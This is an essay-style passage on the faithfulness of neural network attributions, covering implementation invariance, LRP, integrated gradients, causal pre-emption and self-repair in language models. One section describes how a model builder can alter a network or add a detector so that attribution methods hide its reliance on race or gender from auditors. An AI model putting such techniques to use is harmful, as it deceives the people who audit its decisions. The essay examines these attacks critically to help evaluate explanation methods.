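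A disconnected feature has no effect on the output and no part in the computation behind it, so external and internal faithfulness both require giving it no credit. This is why occlusion, a purely external method, does so well on a test of internal wiring. A test that distinguishes the two kinds of faithfulness needs a feature that is connected and active but whose removal leaves the output unchanged.

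## Should two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions?

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, even if their hidden layers work differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such networks must receive identical attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. This requirement is the main principled argument for the external sense of faithfulness. If it is right, an attribution should contain no information about a network's internal structure that can't be inferred from its outputs.

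They give two reasons. The first is that attributing an output to input features means assigning those features credit or blame for it, and this definition doesn't involve hidden layers. The second is that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so different settings of the weights can produce the same function, and the random starting weights may determine which setting training reaches. A rejected loan applicant could reasonably object if the stated reason for the rejection depended on the random starting weights even though no decision about any applicant did.

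The first reason does little to settle the question, because anyone who wants attributions to reflect the computation would define the word differently. The second is better, but it holds only if the two settings of the weights don't differ in any way that matters to the reader.

Uniqueness theorems have given implementation invariance some authority, but they can't be evidence for it because they assume it. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods, which add up slopes along a route from the baseline to the input, are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance and three other conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove new uniqueness results from other conditions. But they define an attribution method as a rule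 that takes a mathematical function as its input, which makes implementation invariance true by definition. The older theorems came from economics and were about how to share a project's cost, and a cost function has no network implementation for the shares to depend on.

### Why gradients pass and LRP fails

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because of the chain rule. If an input g determines a hidden value h, which determines the output f, then:

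∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂g

Software computes the right-hand side layer by layer, but the result equals the left-hand side, which depends only on the function. How the network computes h therefore makes no difference. Integrated gradients uses only slopes, so it gives the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Methods that only run the network on altered inputs, such as leave-one-out and SHAP, also do this because they never use the hidden values.

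LRP and DeepLIFT pass finite amounts backward instead of slopes. When several inputs meet at a unit, the rule has to divide an amount among them, and the result can depend on where in the network that happens. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that show this:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the first ReLU. If x₁ is at least 1, the two calculations agree, and if x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), both outputs are 1.

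In f, the last unit receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The basic LRP rule divides the credit in that proportion and gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the last unit receives 2 and −1, so its LRP scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

This failure depends on the rule giving no credit to the constant −1. If the constant keeps its own share, LRP gives the inputs 3 and −1 in both networks, and the constant gets the remaining −1. Each input's score then equals the input times its gradient, as is usual for basic LRP. Multiplication causes a problem that is harder to fix.

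### Multiplying three numbers in a different order

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, multiply activations by one another as well as by fixed weights. AttnLRP, the transformer version of LRP, splits the credit for a product of two activations equally between them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the function f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

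Suppose the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. Going backward, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's 12 equally, so x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, network computes (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, network computes x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
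| Leave-one-out, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, either network | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out gives each factor the full 24 points, however the factors are grouped. Integrated gradients also pass the invariance test, but they divide the 24 points among the factors.

You and colleagues then tested the effect on a small trained network. In a transformer's attention step, each input position produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The network multiplies queries by keys to get attention weights, normally applies a function called softmax to make the weights positive and add up to 1, and then multiplies the weights by the values. Without softmax, the network can do the two multiplications in either order and get the same result.

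The network had no softmax and was trained on small images of handwritten digits, which it classified with 85% accuracy. Two versions shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for the two versions. The order noticeably affected AttnLRP's scores, which had a correlation of 0.79 between the two versions.

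Integrated gradients passed this invariance test, but they still didn't agree with the effects of removing single pixels. Their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, while AttnLRP's correlations were 0.07 and −0.07. The experiment can't be repeated directly on an ordinary transformer because softmax prevents regrouping, but You and colleagues suspect that similar violations occur there.

### Invariance and accuracy on a language model

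The same paper compares attribution methods on BERT, a 2018 language model, after training it to judge film reviews. CP-LRP, an alternative to AttnLRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the credit through the values. In the table, "sentences" are short extracts from reviews. The removal gap is the difference between the results of two tests. One removes the lowest-scoring words first, which should leave the output high, and the other removes the highest-scoring words first, which should lower it. A larger gap is therefore better.

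| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, sentences | Removal gap, sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, full reviews | Removal gap, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You and colleagues summarise this as a trade-off in which AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests and CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out. Their figures partly support this for sentences but not for full reviews. On sentences, removing the highest-scoring words first lowers the model's output to 0.05 with AttnLRP and 0.22 with CP-LRP. Removing the lowest-scoring words first favours CP-LRP, which keeps the output at 1.00, against 0.88 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, CP-LRP has the larger gap between the two removal orders, and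 the two methods agree with leave-one-out about equally.

They blame much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out on the way it passes credit through softmax. If the network attends equally to every word by default, the rule spreads credit over all of them even when none supplied any evidence. The rule also relies on slopes at the current input, which can miss the effect of completely removing a word. Treating the attention weights as constants in only the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation on sentences from 0.22 to 0.55, compared with 0.29 when only the first six were treated this way.

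Leave-one-out, which You and colleagues use as the reference, has a smaller removal gap than either version of LRP, and on full reviews its gap is less than half of theirs. This may be partly because the removal tests on full reviews take out blocks of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), while leave-one-out scores each token separately. A word's effect in the full review can also differ from its effect when half the review is gone. Leave-one-out is therefore one of several external measures, and an attribution that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

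Integrated gradients, the invariant method, has the worst result in every column. This doesn't refute the invariance requirement, since scores that perfectly described a network's responses would be the same for any equivalent network. But an imperfect method can violate invariance and still describe those responses more accurately than a method that satisfies it, so invariance is weak evidence that an attribution is externally faithful.

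### Moving credit to a disconnected photograph

The violation is more serious when a method gives credit to parts of the input that can't affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) give an example in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. In their DiFull test, a classifier receives only one of four photographs in a grid. LRP with the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions, normally passes this test. But when they add a layer that changes none of the network's outputs, LRP gives nearly all the credit to the other three photographs.

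Most units in the new layer copy the activations from the connected photograph. Two extra units add up the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign. They feed into the next layer with equal weights, so their contributions cancel.

Suppose the connected photograph contributes 5 to a unit in the next layer, and the extra units contribute 100 and −100. The unit still receives 5 in total. The z⁺ rule drops the −100 and divides the credit between the 5 and the 100, so about 95% goes to photographs that have no effect on the output. The basic LRP rule avoids this error because it also passes negative credit back through the extra unit that contributes −100, and the two amounts cancel at the pixels.

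Someone who controls the network's structure could therefore choose which pixels a z⁺ explanation highlights without changing any predictions. A lender could use this to hide its real reasons, and no test of the network's outputs would reveal that the structure had been altered. Someone checking the attribution could still discover that it was misleading by removing the highlighted features and seeing that the prediction stayed the same.

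These scores are also hard to defend on grounds of internal faithfulness. The altered network processes the other photographs but cancels their contributions, so an explanation that counts the +100 and omits the −100 misdescribes the computation as well as the output.

### When the wiring is what someone wants explained

Other violations are easier to defend. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) describes LRP and similar methods as explaining predictions "from a message-passing point of view", which depends on the network's structure by design. The paper regards invariance as desirable "from a functional perspective". But if an explanation is meant to describe how the network produced its output, it should show differences in structure.

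The swapping and merging programs sort every list identically, so implementation invariance would require the same explanation for both. If that explanation describes the steps, it must be wrong about at least one of the programs. Implementation invariance and internal faithfulness therefore can't both hold for every network when explanations describe intermediate steps.

The wiring can also matter in practice, because predicting the effect of further training requires knowing more than the function a network currently computes. Suppose one network computes 4x by multiplying x by 2 and then by 2 again, while another multiplies by 4 and then by 1. If a developer trains both on the same new example, a small gradient step changes the overall multiplier by about 8 units in the first network for every 17 in the second, so the two no longer compute the same function.

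Some differences in wiring are unimportant, however. Reordering the units in a layer changes only their positions in a list. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not affect any other unit. The basic LRP rule gives the same input scores after either change, because each connection still supplies the same share of the next unit's total. A weaker requirement could therefore be that scores stay the same under trivial changes like these but may differ when the intermediate steps differ. Its supporters would have to specify which changes count as trivial.

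Even then, a list of input scores reports the steps poorly. The scores (6, 6, 12) reflect that x₃ joined the product last, but a reader couldn't work that out from the scores. It is also hard to see why joining last should make x₃ twice as important as x₁. The factor of two comes from the rule's convention of splitting equally at each multiplication, not from the network. The opposing view therefore gives a good reason to want explanations that depend on wiring, but it doesn't show that LRP's scores are the right ones.

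### Rewriting the network into a standard form

Canonization is a compromise in which a program rewrites the network into a standard form before LRP is applied. The new form computes the same function but removes some differences in wiring. The usual target is batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations to make training more stable. After training, this step only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds another, so the program can merge it with a neighbouring linear layer. If a layer computes y = 2x and the normalisation then computes 3y − 3, the merged layer computes 6x − 3.

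Some networks need an extra step before the normalisation can be merged with a linear layer. In DenseNet, where each block passes its activations to all later blocks, a ReLU separates the normalisation from the linear layer that follows it. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU, adjusting the ReLU's threshold so that the output stays the same, and then merge the normalisation with the linear layer.

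They compared explanations before and after canonization on four image classifiers, using photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. The faithfulness test blurred regions in the order of their scores and measured the drop in the output, so higher numbers are better. Each cell below gives the result for the original network, then for the rewritten one. The first LRP version uses the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers, and the second weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1.

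| Network | LRP with z⁺ | LRP with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.38, 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.33 |

Canonization clearly improved scores on DenseNet, made no difference on ResNet and worsened them in one case on EfficientNet, so removing an arbitrary difference in wiring doesn't guarantee better scores. Pahde and colleagues present canonization as another option to try, along with the choice of LRP rule. But choosing whether to canonize based on faithfulness scores would mean using an external test to decide which version of the wiring to explain.

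You et al. suggest extending canonization to whole attention blocks. For the three-factor product, one standard form would be a single step that multiplies all three numbers and splits the credit equally, giving (8, 8, 8). This result matches integrated gradients and does not depend on how the factors are grouped. But the standard form omits the intermediate product that the original network computed, either x₁x₂ = 6 or x₂x₃ = 12.

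A complete standard form would convert all networks that compute the same function into the same network. LRP would then fully satisfy implementation invariance, but its attributions would lose any information that the original wiring could have provided. It seems reasonable to stop at merging batch normalisation, because this only combines consecutive linear steps, which few people would want explained separately. Any further canonization needs a justification for each step it removes.

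### Does the same output mean the same reasoning?

There would be no conflict if equivalent networks always reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on this idea. They call it the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state it to make explicit what researchers had taken for granted, and leave whether it is true to later work.

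The assumption holds in one direction, since two models that use the same reasoning will make the same predictions. The converse is false in general, as the sorting programs show, but Jacovi and Goldberg rely on it to derive the rule that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. Without the converse, the different explanations might both be correct. Implementation invariance doesn't need the assumption, because Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution as credit for the output, without reference to reasoning.

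The assumption mattered in a 2019 dispute about whether attention weights explain a language model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model and a text fixed, and often found different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be considered the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this argument to a related assumption, that similar decisions on similar inputs require similar reasoning.

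Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so a set inserted afterwards isn't one the model would have produced. As a fairer test, they proposed training a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that this test rests on the model assumption, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the assumption in the other direction, to show that some explanations carry useful information about a model.

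Wiegreffe and Pinter's test is better because it compares models that could exist. But if a second model succeeds in imitating the first, the two may have learned different ways to reach the same answers, in which case faithful explanations should show different weights. A successful imitation therefore doesn't show that either model's attention weights misdescribe it. It does show that nobody can infer a model's attention weights from its predictions. This refutes the claim that the weights are the only possible explanation of the predictions, which is a claim about behaviour. It leaves open whether the weights describe part of that model's computation.

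### Equal on every input or only on the data

The argument from imitation has another gap, because implementation invariance applies only when two models' outputs match on every possible input, and no experiment on a dataset can establish that. A model that imitates another on a set of film reviews may behave quite differently on other texts, such as reviews with words missing.

Even very simple networks can make the same decisions on all the data and still have different correct attributions. Suppose again that applicants in the lender's data have a guarantor exactly when they have a salary. One network outputs x₁, the salary, and another outputs x₂, the guarantor, so they make identical decisions about every applicant in the data. For an applicant with both, the leave-one-out scores are (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second, and both are correct. Applying the model assumption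 to decisions on the data alone would therefore make leave-one-out count as unfaithful, even though it is the most straightforward external measure.

People can exploit this gap by altering a network to fool attribution methods. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, warn that a lender could use such manipulation to hide a model's dependence on race or gender. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) demonstrates one version. Its system uses a biased model for inputs that look like real records and a harmless model for inputs that look like the artificial ones LIME and SHAP create by altering features. The explanation then lists the harmless model's features, while real people still receive the biased decisions.

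Anders and colleagues used slopes for a similar purpose the same year, in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. The lender's data can illustrate the principle. Start with f = x₁ + x₂ and add a term that is zero whenever the two features are equal:

f̃ = x₁ + x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

For any c, f and f̃ give the same outputs on the data. The gradient of f is (1, 1), and that of f̃ is (1 + c, 1 − c). If c = 100, the scores become 101 and −99, so the guarantor seems to count heavily against applicants, although no decision in the data has changed. Anders and colleagues proved that such changes can make a classifier's gradient explanations look like almost anything without affecting its behaviour on the data.

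Neither attack violates implementation invariance, because the original and altered networks compute different functions. The misleading explanations are correct in a narrow sense, since LIME accurately describes how Slack's system treats artificial records and the gradient is the true slope of f̃. But whether an attribution is externally faithful can depend on inputs that no applicant will submit. Restricting external faithfulness to the data doesn't solve this, because outputs on the data alone don't determine what happens when one feature changes by itself.

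Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that points along directions in which the data vary. In the lender's data, the features always change together, so this correction gives (1, 1) for both f and f̃ and removes the effect of the manipulation. But for the network that uses only the salary, it changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (½, ½), which gives half the credit to the guarantor, a feature the network doesn't use. Realistic removal also gives credit to unused features when they are correlated with used ones. Someone who inspected the network's wiring could see that the guarantor feature isn't used, and could also find Slack's detector.

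### Language models with similar attention but different attributions

Most pairs of real models agree only partly, even on ordinary data. How much one such model reveals about another now matters in practice, because outside researchers can inspect the internals of open models but not those of most commercial ones. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues measured how well one model can stand in for another. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about a short passage.

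For each question, they recorded how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other. They removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change, which gave a leave-one-out score for every sentence. They also measured how much attention each sentence received. The table gives r² for the median pair of open models. Here r² is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other model's numbers explains.

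| Comparison between two open models | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Strength of preference for an answer | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.40 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| One model's attention against the other's leave-one-out scores | 0.005 |

The models attended to much the same sentences, but their attention barely predicted which sentences affected their answers. This may be partly because attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can move the answer either way. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low agreement on leave-one-out scores, because repeated measurements showed that an r² of at least 0.91 was achievable. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, the median across all eleven models fell from 0.45 to 0.17.

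Internal measurements partly explain why. The size of the change in the final hidden representation when a sentence was removed was similar across models, with an r² of 0.84. How closely that change aligned with the direction separating "yes" from "no" was much less consistent, with an r² of 0.20. Removing a sentence can therefore change two models' representations by the same amount but affect their answers differently.

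Much of the agreement in the models' preferences came from choosing the same answer, so it would be too simple to conclude that they agree on answers but disagree on reasons. Chlenski and colleagues also took only the questions that both models got right and analyzed those whose correct answer was "yes" separately from those whose correct answer was "no". Within each group, the median r² was only about 0.2 for strength of preference but above 0.5 for leave-one-out scores. The choice of questions can therefore change whether two models agree more on their predictions or on their attributions.

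None of these models are functionally equivalent, so their different attributions don't violate implementation invariance. But the result is a reason not to assume that two models rely on the same evidence just because their answers or attention are similar, though sometimes they do. Qwen 2.5-14B, used as a stand-in for GPT-4o, correctly identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of the cases where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and in 47% of the others. An auditor can measure that support with access only to Qwen, and could use it to judge which of Qwen's explanations are more likely to apply to GPT-4o.

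## Can a feature take part in the computation if removing it changes nothing?

Chlenski and colleagues compared what language models relied on by removing one sentence at a time. That works only if losing a sentence changes the answer, and sometimes it doesn't, because another sentence can do the same job. The salary and the guarantor were interchangeable in this way in the earlier loan example. Leave out the repayment record and let either of the two be enough for approval. With x₁ for the salary and x₂ for the guarantor as before, the network's output is:

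f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

An applicant with both gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means approval. The output stays at 1 if one of the two is missing and falls to 0 only if both are.

For the applicant with both, the leave-one-out scores are (0, 0). The gradient, (1 − x₂, 1 − x₁), is also (0, 0). Taken at face value, these scores give neither feature any credit for the approval. The Shapley values are (½, ½), because whichever feature is restored first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other then adds nothing. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) give the same answer, since both slopes fall steadily from 1 to 0 along the line to (1, 1) and average ½.

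### One function, three networks

The formula for f doesn't specify how a network calculates it. The table gives three ways, with the scores for the applicant who has both features.

| Network | Calculation | At (1, 1) | Leave-one-out | Shapley values and integrated gradients | Basic LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary-first | x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂ | 1 + 0 × 1 | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) |
| Guarantor-first | x₂ + (1 − x₂)x₁ | 1 + 0 × 1 | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
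| Symmetric | 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | 1 − 0 × 0 | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |

Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ in every row. The three networks therefore give the same output for every input, so no test that only changes inputs and reads outputs can distinguish them. Their internal computations differ, though. In the salary-first network, the salary supplies the whole output, and the network multiplies the guarantor's value by zero. The guarantor-first network does the reverse. In the symmetric network, the two inputs play equal parts. An ordinary ReLU network can also be salary-first, for example by calculating x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for inputs of 0 or 1.

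This is a problem for defining faithfulness by removal. In the salary-first network, the salary carries the entire output, yet removing it changes nothing, so a definition based on single removals requires giving it a score of zero. The Shapley values avoid that result, but they give half the credit to a guarantor whose value the network multiplied by zero. Any method that satisfies implementation invariance must give the salary-first and guarantor-first networks the same scores, so it can't single out the right feature in both.

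LRP singles out the right feature in both, which favours following the wiring. Its result for the symmetric network is less impressive. The constant 1 supplies the output there and the product is zero, so if the constant keeps its share, LRP assigns it all the credit and gives the inputs none. The symmetry of the wiring implies that the two inputs should have equal scores, but it doesn't determine whether those scores should be 0, ½ or 1.

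### Dependence and production

Philosophers have long discussed cases with this structure. In overdetermination, two causes together produce an effect that either would have produced alone. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) gives an example of pre-emption in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter, even though the shattering didn't depend on her throw.

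Suzy's throw presumably changes exactly when and how the bottle breaks, so it still makes a difference if we measure the effect finely enough. Hall's Smart Rock example removes even that difference. Billy now throws a rock with sensors and an engine, programmed to break the bottle in exactly the same way at the same moment if Suzy's rock strays at all. Suzy's throw is still the cause, but it makes no difference of any kind. Likewise, when x₂ = 1, the salary-first network's output is x₁ + (1 − x₁), which is 1 whatever value x₁ takes.

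Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which holds if the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, which holds if the cause helps to bring the effect about. An effect can also depend on a cause that does not help to produce it. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy, far away, shoots down an enemy who would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but on Hall's account the shot does not help to produce it.

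A lender's network could have that structure too. Let a be a salary, b a recorded default and c a document proving that the record is an error, and let the output be a(1 − b(1 − c)). An applicant with all three gets 1, but without the document gets 0. The document only stops the default from cancelling the salary. If a faithful list included only what produced the approval, it could omit the document, and the applicant would have good reason to complain. So production, like dependence, is not a complete guide to what an attribution should include. The symmetric network also works by prevention. Each input stops the product from cancelling the constant 1, which is why LRP assigns zero to both inputs.

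Matching Hall's dependence with external faithfulness and his production with internal faithfulness is a fairly loose analogy, since he writes about events rather than networks, and his production involves chains of events in space and time. Others apply the theory of causation directly to networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects overdetermination and pre-emption to neurons and attention heads, the parallel units that move information between words in a transformer. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, define explanations as "actual causes" among the input features, using a formal theory by Halpern and Pearl. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses the same theory to justify explaining an image's label by a minimal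 set of pixels that can reproduce it. These two input-based methods identify causes among features, not hidden units, so they would not separate the lender's three networks.

The formal theory can separate them if its model includes the intermediate steps. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that a model in which the bottle shatters if either child throws can't distinguish two simultaneous hits from a case where Suzy's rock arrives first. The solution is to add variables for the hits:

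Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = min(Billy throws, 1 − Suzy hits)

Bottle shatters = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

For values of 0 and 1, this is the salary-first network, with x₁ as Suzy's throw and x₂ as Billy's. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the test. If we cancel Suzy's hit but hold Billy's at its actual value, a miss, the bottle survives, so her hit is a cause.

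The same experiment works on the network. If we remove the salary while holding the second term, (1 − x₁)x₂, at its clean value of 0, the output falls from 1 to 0. If we remove the guarantor while holding the first term at 1, the output stays at 1. In the symmetric network, no choice of values to hold reveals an effect of removing either input alone. The experiment can therefore distinguish the wirings, but it requires access to the hidden units.

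Philosophers have not settled which relation matters more. The dissertation *Production, not Dependence* argues that causation is production alone and that dependence belongs to the theory of explanation. An attribution is meant to explain, so someone could accept that view and still prefer the external sense. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main theories can fully reduce causation to something else, though several help distinguish useful concepts of it.

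### Removing features in groups

Defenders of the external sense can remove several features at once. Removing the salary and the guarantor together lowers the output by 1, while removing either alone leaves it unchanged. This difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects shows that the two features are redundant. Tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also show this, because the pair is fully comprehensive and each feature is sufficient alone. Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. If we start from an applicant with neither feature, adding either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so the effect of each is visible.

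Some methods build this into the scores. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) defines a pixel's "sufficient responsibility", which is zero if no sufficient explanation contains that pixel. A redundant feature still gets credit under such a score if it belongs to some set that can produce the output. The result would correctly describe the behaviour of the lender's network, since either a salary or a guarantor is enough and the applicant has both.

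Group removal is a good answer to the objection that removal tests can't detect redundant features. But it can't show whether one feature pre-empted the other or both contributed, because all three networks respond identically to every removal, whole or partial.

A defender of the external sense may reply that there is nothing more to know, because the missing fact makes no difference to any decision the network could give. This reply is consistent, but it makes the external sense true by stipulation and abandons the idea that an attribution shows how the network reached its output.

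Testing every group of features is rarely practical, and when two features back each other up completely, removing them one at a time doesn't show which groups to test.

### Several correct explanations for one output

Even when someone can test every group, the results do not reduce to a single list. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) shows this with programs simple enough to read. One program scores film reviews by checking for "very good", then "nice", then "good". It gives 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6 for the first one it finds, and 0 if it finds none. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it outputs 0.7.

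The smallest set of words that produces this score is "nice" alone. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the program would have given 0.6 for "good" if "nice" had been absent. Camburu accepts both explanations as correct. The smallest set describes what the program used on this review, and the Shapley values describe how it behaves on the review and altered versions of it.

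In this case, the smallest sufficient set matches the program's steps, since the program stops at "nice" and never reaches its rule for "good". But in another of Camburu's examples, the Shapley values are more accurate. A program scores opinions of a beer's taste and links each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", it links the first "amazing" to taste and the second to smell. If a test hides everything except "Tastes" and the second "amazing", the program links the second "amazing" to taste, because the word "smell" is gone. These two words therefore form a second sufficient set, although the program did not combine them when it read the whole text. The Shapley values are 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

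Neither way of summarising the removals recovers the program's steps in both examples. Camburu leaves the choice between them to users, asks developers to state which one their method aims for, and suggests that the two together might give a complete picture. They would not do so for the lender's three networks, which all have the same Shapley values and the same smallest sufficient sets (the salary alone and the guarantor alone).

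### When a network compensates for a missing part

Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the problem if we still test an internal part by removing it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 1,209 prompts that required it to recall a fact. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the predicted word. They also measured how much that score fell when they ablated the layer, by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt.

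They expected ablating a layer to lower the predicted word's score by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, because ablation could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Other late layers, which normally lower the score, lowered it by less. Around the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

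McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair with a toy function in which a backup supplies a value only if the main part fails to, as in the salary-first network. They ask whether the layer that was active in the intact network is responsible for the output, or the parts that compensate when that layer is removed, and suggest using the theory of actual causality to answer this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect when ablating single attention heads on ordinary training text, in models from several families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied widely from word to word, and some ablations even improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales all the activations, so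 part of the effect does not come from backup components.

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three primary heads help write the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the primaries and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

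Mueller expected single ablations to find the primary part in such cases and miss only the backup. That holds if the repair is incomplete, but when the repair is as thorough as this one, single ablations can nearly miss the primary part too.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, slope and ablation effect as an irrelevant part. Their method therefore removes the primary heads first and ranks the remaining heads by how much their ablation effect grows. It scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665.

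But the analyst has to name the primary heads in advance. In the lender's network, the effect of removing the guarantor grows from 0 to 1 once the salary is removed, and the effect of removing the salary grows just as much once the guarantor is removed. The analyst can tell from this that the two are redundant, but not which is the backup.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, adapt the solution to the rock-throwing case. They replace a group of heads' activations with those from a different prompt, while holding some later parts, called witnesses, at their clean values so they can't compensate. Without witnesses, the backup heads in GPT-2 wrongly scored higher than the primaries, 0.74 to 0.14. When they averaged over many choices of witnesses, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' high scores suggest that, unlike Billy, they were already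 contributing before anyone removed the primaries.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation doesn't switch anything on. Suppose one part adds 10 to the output and another always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, leaving 6. Deleting the first part lowers the output by 6, not 10, because the second part stops subtracting 4. The 4 that isn't lost looks like a repair, though no part has started doing anything new. Ahmad and colleagues call a part like the second one a counterweight.

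To test this, they gradually changed the strength of an internal signal, instead of deleting it, in four language models that judged whether statements were true. A part that switches on after damage should stay level and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond linearly. Of 81 internal directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of those worked against the signal. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test responded the same way, all as counterweights. The evidence comes mostly from one true-or-false task, and the responses were linear only within the range of activations that occur naturally.

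A straight-line response doesn't rule out pre-emption, however. In the salary-first network with a guarantor present, the second term is 1 − x₁, which rises in a straight line as the salary disappears and ends up supplying the whole output. Where a part's line begins and ends determines whether the part merely stops subtracting or takes over. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely went from opposing the right answer to supporting it.

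Not every behaviour has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to represent whether something is alive, searched again for replacements, and found almost none. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Mueller observed in 2024 that no one had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, because causes inside networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

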